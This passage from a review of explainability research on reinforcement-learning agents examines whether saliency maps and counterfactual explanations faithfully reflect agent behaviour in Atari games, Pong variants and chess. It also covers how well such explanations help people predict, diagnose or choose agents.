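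The paper also reports no correlation for the blur maps, but its data contain a weak one. In normal play, all five correlations are negative, between −0.19 and −0.32, with very small p-values, so closer enemies did tend to be brighter on those maps. The experiment casts doubt on whether closeness caused the brightness, since moving the enemies mostly failed to reproduce the pattern. Enemy 1 is a possible exception, with a p-value of 0.01, though there is about a 10% chance of getting at least one p-value that low in ten such tests by chance alone. Enemy 1 also had the most data, so the tests on the other four had less power to detect an effect.

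Distance on the screen is a crude measure of danger in Amidar. Atrey and colleagues added up the horizontal and vertical distances, but the figures move along passages, so an enemy one passage away can be close on the screen and far away by any route. An agent that responded only to enemies about to cut it off could show almost no correlation with distance on the screen. As in Breakout, the experiment also didn't measure the hypothesised behaviour, which here was avoiding collisions.

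### A false map or a false reading

An accurate saliency map can fail these tests, because they assume that a learned policy should treat equivalent situations alike and that a tunnel's saliency therefore shouldn't depend on where the tunnel is. A good player would treat them alike, but a network may have learned something much narrower. Suppose a Breakout agent nearly always digs on the right and has learned a routine for that one tunnel. Blurring the tunnel on the right would change its logits, but blurring a tunnel on the left would not. An accurate map would then highlight the tunnel in the original frame but not in the mirrored one.

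The Breakout experiment counts against the general claim that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues similarly write that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels". The experiment doesn't show that the original map was wrong about the original frame.

To find out whether a map is wrong, a researcher has to compare it with what the agent does when the game changes the object in question:

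| Map at the object | Behaviour when the object changes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Changes | The object matters, as the map indicates; how the agent uses it is still open |
| Bright | Stays the same | The map is wrong, or the change spared the feature the agent uses |
| Dark | Changes | The map missed something the agent uses, or the change confused the agent |
| Dark | Stays the same | The map is consistent with the behaviour |

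The Amidar score belongs in the first row. The Breakout and enemy experiments don't fit into the table because they measured changes in saliency, not what the agent did. So none of the three case studies shows that a map was false. Scrambling a network's weights is a more direct test of the map, and some saliency methods fail it.

Maier and colleagues cite this work as showing that popular explanations of Atari agents are frequently unfalsifiable and "do not hold up". The survey supports the point about missing tests, but the experiments cover only one agent in each of two games, which is too few to support a general verdict. The tunnelling claim was already well known, but the researchers formed the two Amidar hypotheses by watching their own agent play. It is easier to defend their advice to treat saliency maps as an exploratory tool for suggesting hypotheses that other experiments can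 test.

### Comparing agents object by object

Beylier and colleagues follow that advice and also show that maps can be much more useful when researchers stop interpreting single frames. They total the saliency for each object and compare the totals between agents. If the method favours large or high-contrast objects, that bias affects every agent's map of the same frames, so it can't easily explain a difference between agents.

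Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, not perturbation. It divides up the network's output among the neurons of the last hidden layer and then divides each neuron's share among the pixels. The share of an object $o$ is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is a set of 50 frames, $S$ contains the neurons that together account for 90% of the output, $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, and $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ is the part of that neuron's relevance that falls on the object. Suppose two neurons have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, the first puts 70% of its relevance on the bricks, and the second puts 30% there. The bricks' share is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

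The figures for the Breakout bricks, about 60% for the two DQN types and 20% for the actor-critic agents, came from ten agents trained with each of four algorithms. All four kinds of agent first shifted their focus from the bricks to the ball and paddle, but only the DQN types later shifted back. Skill doesn't explain the difference, because QR-DQN (a DQN variant that predicts a range of possible returns) scored about 400 points, as did the actor-critic algorithms PPO and A2C, while DQN scored about 200.

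Recolouring the bricks tested the prediction that this change would harm the DQN types more than the other agents. At times during training, the DQN types lost almost all their points when the bricks were recoloured. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent. This control makes it less likely that the DQN types scored worse merely because the frames were unfamiliar.

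Algorithms differ in many ways, so the bricks' large share of saliency and the agents' fragility could still have separate causes. A further experiment varied only the size of DQN's replay buffer, which stores past steps of play for repeated training. As the buffer grew from 100 to 1,000,000 steps, the bricks' share rose from roughly 25% to 60%, and agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. This is stronger evidence that the saliency map and the fragility are linked, although it comes from three agents per buffer size and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

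Gradient maps also showed the emphasis on the bricks. So did the blur, but in a version adapted to measure changes in the last hidden layer instead of the logits. In the actor-critic agents, both the policy and the value estimate depend on this layer, so the replication doesn't show that the bricks affected the choice of action. The blur was also much less precise. In a custom version of Pong, it put over 60% of the saliency on the background, while relevance propagation put most of it on the objects.

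The shares depend partly on what the objects look like. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their version of Pong, the ball's share was much larger even before the agent was trained. Comparing different objects within one profile is therefore less reliable than comparing the same object between agents. The method also requires someone to list the objects beforehand, and it can't represent relations such as the distance between ball and paddle.

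### Two balls

The custom Pong was designed to test whether saliency predicts what an agent will do. It had two versions, each with a second ball added to ordinary Pong. In one, the second ball brought no reward. In the other, the agent earned a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents on each version and found that the first ball had the larger share of the saliency when the second ball brought no reward, while the second ball had the larger share when it affected the score.

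They then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which the agent could reach one ball or the other but not both. The agents more often went for the ball with the larger share. The researchers also swapped the balls' colours and trained new agents, which showed the same preferences. The difference in shares also appeared with the other three kinds of map, including the blur, but less clearly.

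Someone who knew the rewards could have predicted the agents' main preferences without the maps. The maps were more informative about the worthless ball, which kept a noticeable share of the saliency after training. In the trials, the agents did sometimes go for it, although it earned them nothing.

A third experiment, with a simulated arm that presses buttons, is less conclusive. The agents relied more on signals from the arm's joints than on vision, which suggested that they had memorised where the buttons were. Saliency on the buttons was higher for new agents trained with buttons that moved around. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested directly whether they had memorised the positions.

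### Simpler games that agents fail

Delfosse and colleagues used an agent that chooses its moves with a readable decision tree to discover that Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle. The tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable guide than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. When they removed the opponent from the tree agent's inputs and retrained it, the agent could play both normal Pong and a version with an invisible opponent.

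Another of their altered versions makes the game easier by having the opponent return the ball and then stand still until the agent has hit it back. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) build such versions in *HackAtari* by overwriting values in the console's memory while the original game runs. They have to work out which values to overwrite. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and overwriting one of them does nothing because the game restores it at the next step.

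In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents for 17 games on changes of this kind. Most of the changes were meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The table shows scores before and after some of them. IMPALA is an actor-critic algorithm whose agents here used a more complex network.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
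|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout, ball and paddle red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

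About 130 people also each played one of 15 games, first in the original version and then with a change. Average scores rose after the change in 13 of the games. Practice on the original probably contributed, but it can hardly explain why people improved after changes that made most agents' scores collapse.

Pong is the clearest case where a saliency map may well be accurate but its interpretation is misleading. The opponent's paddle matters to the DQN and PPO agents, as their maps indicate, but the agents use it in a way that fails as soon as the paddle stops following the ball. The altered game is still winnable. In the *HackAtari* experiments, PPO agents trained on the altered version reached 18.1, while those trained on normal Pong fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the game was altered.

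Even here, a falling score doesn't prove that the agent follows the opponent's paddle. These agents had never seen a motionless opponent while the ball was coming towards them, and the unfamiliar scene may have disrupted their play in some other way. Recording how the agent's paddle moves would help distinguish these explanations. If the ball heads for the top of the court while the opponent stands at the bottom, an agent that follows the opponent should move down, while one whose play is disrupted should move erratically.

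Other failures have little to do with what the agent looks at. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to her joey, but agents learn to earn points by punching monkeys on the way. Without monkeys, an agent that never learned to climb scores nothing. Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents trained from scratch on the version without enemies also scored 0, while people improved from 2,344 to 12,200. The agent's failure doesn't show that it misread the screen, so it is weak evidence about whether a saliency map was right.

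The DQN agents tested by Blüml and colleagues did no worse with red bricks, which complicates the account given by Beylier and colleagues. Another DQN variant in the same experiments, i-DQN, fell from 259 to 103. Agents of this kind usually see the game in greyscale, so one new colour may change the bricks' brightness much more than another. The agents also came from different training runs. Blüml and colleagues did not measure how much saliency their agents put on the bricks. If saliency predicts this weakness, the i-DQN agents should put a larger share of their saliency on the bricks than the DQN agents do.

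## What people learn from these explanations

The 46 claims in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* came from researchers who knew how their saliency maps worked, but many explanations are meant for people who know much less. Studies have asked such people to pick the explanation they prefer, predict the agent's next move, spot a flawed agent, work out what an agent is pursuing, or solve a chess puzzle. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another.

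### Agreement with intuition

Cheng and colleagues surveyed 41 people about StateMask, recruiting whoever was easy to reach (convenience sampling). Of the participants, 29% were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it, and 20% had never heard of it. They watched videos of the football game Kick-And-Defend in which four methods had highlighted the critical time steps, and chose the highlights that best matched their intuition. StateMask received 71% of the votes when the agent was near-optimal and 59% when it was weaker, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

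Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask is better than the other methods at helping people understand an agent's policy. But they didn't test the participants' understanding, and an explanation can please people because it shows what they already expected. Suppose an agent acts for the expected reason in 80 of 100 situations. An explanation that always showed the expected reason would match people's intuition all 100 times, while a faithful one would match it only 80 times, so the unfaithful explanation would score higher in a preference survey.

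In one clip that Iyer and colleagues showed people, Ms. Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of the people who saw ordinary screenshots, 75% expected the agent to go left, and nearly all of those gave the cherry as the reason. The agent went down, so a saliency map that highlighted the cherry would have matched most people's intuition but been wrong.

Intuition is probably least reliable for weak agents, whose critical moments include mistakes that a sensible viewer wouldn't expect. StateMask did get fewer votes for the weaker agent, but the difference is only about five people.

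Ratings of realism have a similar limitation. Olson and colleagues had 30 people play Space Invaders for five minutes and then rate 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Frames from the game averaged 4.97, counterfactual images 4.00, and images from a stripped-down version of the generator 1.93. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, but it was almost a full point, so the result is weak evidence that people can't tell them apart. A realistic image is easier to interpret, but its realism doesn't show whether the agent would act differently in the situation pictured.

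### Predicting the next move

Predicting the agent's next move is a stricter test because each prediction can be checked against what the agent did. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people ten clips of Ms. Pac-Man, each ending just before the agent had to choose a direction. Half of the participants then saw the last three frames as screenshots, and the other half saw them as object saliency maps. The screenshot group predicted 56.5% of the moves correctly and the map group 58.0%, which is not a significant difference.

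The comparison is not entirely fair to either group. The maps replaced the screenshots, so the people who saw them couldn't see the maze walls and couldn't always tell what an object was. But the last map scored objects by their effect on the Q-value of the agent's chosen move, which was the move people had to predict. The map could therefore give them a clue that nobody would have when forecasting a future decision.

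The results also differed greatly between clips, which the averages don't show. In the clip with the cherry, 60% of the map group correctly predicted that the agent would go down. The maps helped in one other clip, and the screenshots were better in a third.

Some people may have struggled to relate the maps to the game at all. In a separate task, the same 40 participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to the clip they had just watched. They were right 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, so more practice might have improved their predictions too.

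Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with another kind of explanation, called reward bars. Their agent learned a separate Q-value for each type of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and added them up to choose its action:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Each bar shows one of these parts. Suppose one attack has a value of +80 for damage to enemies and −10 for damage to friends, and another has +90 and −40. The totals are 70 and 50, and the bars show that the agent prefers the first attack because it puts friends at less risk.

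The saliency maps showed how perturbing an object's properties, such as turning a friend into an enemy or changing its health by 30%, affected each bar. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, saw the saliency maps, the bars, both or neither. In a simple strategy game, they predicted which of four parts of the game map the agent would attack at each of 14 decisions. They saw the agent's choice and any explanation only after each prediction, so an explanation could help only with later decisions.

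None of the four groups improved over time, and accuracy depended mostly on the situation. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people given no explanation predicted correctly. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

At three decisions, people who saw both maps and bars made the worst predictions, and people who saw neither made the best. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while those with none could rely on a simple rule such as "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health". The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

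### Describing how the agent works

At the end of the session, the participants wrote down how they thought the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the answers against a list of correct ideas. Participants who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars seem to have contributed more than the maps. Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

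The bars also revealed a fault in the agent. It had sometimes attacked its own side at random during training, so it had learned to expect penalties for friendly fire even when it was attacking enemies. Eight people noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. There is weaker evidence that the maps were especially good for showing anything. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. But about half of all participants had seen maps, and a split of 10 to 5 could easily be chance.

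A person can learn to explain an agent better without getting better at predicting its actions. This may be partly because many correct statements about an agent are too general to be used to predict what it will do in a particular case. For example, someone can know that the agent maximises its long-term score and still not know to which of four targets it assigns the highest value.

### Spotting the flawed agent

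Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two of the Breakout agents from their hint-pixel experiment, one that relied on the hints and one that had to play from the game itself. The students watched videos of both agents and said which had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

| Answer | Plain videos | Videos with saliency |
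|---|---|---|
| Agent without useful hints (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that relied on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. However, every student saw the plain videos first, so they had watched the agents for longer by the time they answered with the maps. Being asked the same question again may also have suggested that their first answer was wrong. Showing half of the students the plain videos twice would have separated these effects from the effect of the maps.

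The students' other answers suggest that the maps made a difference. Before seeing them, 67.7% thought that the agent with the hints mainly used the ball. Afterwards, 67.7% named the hint pixels, and students who changed their minds about robustness generally cited "the green dots". Watching the plain videos again probably would not have produced that answer. But 13 of the 31 students still failed to pick the more robust agent.

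Olson and colleagues used a similar sequence but included a comparison group. Their 60 participants watched one full game of Space Invaders by a normal agent and one by the agent that could not see its own ship, and said which agent was malfunctioning. They then studied 20 frames with explanations, ticked the objects they thought each agent paid attention to, saw a chart of their own answers, and judged the agents again. Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual images as explanations, and the other half saw the nearest real frame in which the agent acted differently.

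| Explanation | Judgement | Correct | Wrong | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | Before | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Generated images | After | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Nearest real frames | Before | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| Nearest real frames | After | 14 | 9 | 7 |

With the generated images, correct answers rose from 57% to 90%. The group with real frames also answered twice and got a chart of its own answers, but its correct answers fell from 63% to 47%, so answering twice can't explain the first group's improvement. The fall was not statistically significant. The paper says in one place that both kinds of explanation significantly improved detection, which contradicts its figures for the real frames.

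Nobody could name the missing object correctly before seeing the explanations. Afterwards, 60% of the people shown generated images could, compared with 17% of those shown real frames. Someone guessing both the agent and the object at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the images can help people find a flaw, but this flaw was easy to see in them. In the generated images for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, so people only had to notice which object always stayed the same. They also knew that exactly one agent had a faulty sensor, and they chose the missing object from a list of four. Someone testing a real agent would rarely know that it had a flaw.

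### Recognising a strategy and choosing an agent

In GANterfactual-RL, Huber and colleagues set a harder task, using three Ms. Pac-Man agents that could all see the whole game but were trained with different rewards. One received the game's normal points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts, one received points only for eating power pills, and one received a small reward for every step it survived. Participants saw five important states for each agent and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They scored one point per agent if they chose the right object and no wrong ones.

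The average score out of 3 was 0.80 for people who saw only the states, 1.18 for those who also saw images from Olson's method, and 1.65 for those who saw images from GANterfactual-RL. The last group scored significantly higher than each of the others. Huber and colleagues had predicted that Olson's images would lower scores, so their planned test can't confirm that those images helped, although the average score was higher with them than without.

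The exclusion criteria may have inflated the improvement. The study recruited 30 people per group and removed those who never looked at the counterfactual images, gave nonsensical answers or finished much too quickly. This left 23 people in the GANterfactual-RL group, 28 in the group with Olson's images and all 30 in the group without images. Nobody in the group without images could be removed for not looking at them, so the exclusions may have removed more of the careless people from the other two groups.

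The better understanding didn't help people choose between agents. When participants said which agent in each pair they would want to play for them, first to score points and then to survive, the groups didn't differ significantly. Choosing requires knowledge of the game as well as the agent, and common sense is misleading here. The survival agent lasted about 6,490 steps on average but scored 944 points, while the agent trained on the normal rewards lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036.

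People's satisfaction did not match their understanding either. Those who saw no counterfactual images understood the agents least but rated the explanations they received 3.77 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.20 from people who saw Olson's images. The GANterfactual-RL group was no more satisfied than the group without images. Some participants complained about visual errors in the images, and the images also take effort to interpret.

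An earlier study of a similar task, *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), added saliency maps to summaries of an agent's play, with moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. The maps didn't improve people's understanding more than the summaries alone did, and participants reached 37% of the maximum score. The maps didn't increase satisfaction either, although the choice of moments did affect it.

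*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined summaries with reward bars instead, and participants reached 60%. The GANterfactual-RL average of 1.65 out of 3 is 55%, but the two percentages come from different experiments, so they don't establish a ranking. Reward bars work only for agents built to learn separate Q-values.

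### Solving chess puzzles

Puri and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people do the agent's task themselves. They gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
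| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Blur method's score | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Fall in Q-value (Iyer) | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

With SARFA's maps, the share of puzzles players solved rose by almost 16 percentage points, and they took about ten seconds less per puzzle. With either of the other two maps, players did worse than with no map. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps based on the blur method's score often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the winning idea. They describe the maps based on the fall in Q-value as marginally better than none, but in their results players did much worse with these maps, so either the description or the figure must be wrong.

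The SARFA map in this study works as a hint because it highlights the pieces that matter for the engine's move, which in these puzzles is the solution. Better results with the map show that it contains useful information about that move, but not that the players could predict the engine's moves in other positions. Giving the players new puzzles without maps afterwards would have tested whether they had learned anything lasting.

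### When the explanation contains the answer

People mostly improved when the explanation showed something close to the answer, such as glowing hint pixels, a ship that never moved or the pieces involved in a winning move. They gained little when they had to combine the explanation with their own knowledge of the game to predict a move or choose an agent. The saliency maps added to HIGHLIGHTS summaries are an exception, because they didn't help even though people only had to identify important objects. This may be because a map can highlight several objects without showing whether the agent is approaching or avoiding them.

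Poor explanations can also leave people worse off than no explanation, as two of the maps did in chess. It is therefore not safe to assume that people will ignore an unhelpful explanation.

Newer methods are designed to show people the consequences of an action directly. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents SPOT, which samples actions from the agent's policy and simulates what would follow. In a demonstration with a traffic-light controller, it samples 100 actions at each point and simulates three decisions ahead. It then compares the most likely future with an alternative and advises a human operator to trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

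Gozlan and Goldman compare SPOT with SHAP, which uses Shapley values to score how much each input influenced the current action. SHAP's scores are the counterpart of a saliency map for an agent that receives a list of numbers instead of an image. The comparison doesn't include image saliency maps. It uses one scenario, designed to expose the weakness of explaining a single moment. A broken-down car blocks a lane beyond the range of the sensors, so the agent's input looks normal while a queue builds up. At one decision during the blockage, SPOT advised the operator to intervene, while SHAP only showed which inputs had influenced the agent's choice.

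Gozlan and Goldman did not test SPOT with people and leave user studies to future work. Those studies would need to measure whether operators override the agent at the right times, including when SPOT's advice is wrong, because an operator who simply obeyed the advice would do well whenever it was correct, without understanding the agent any better.
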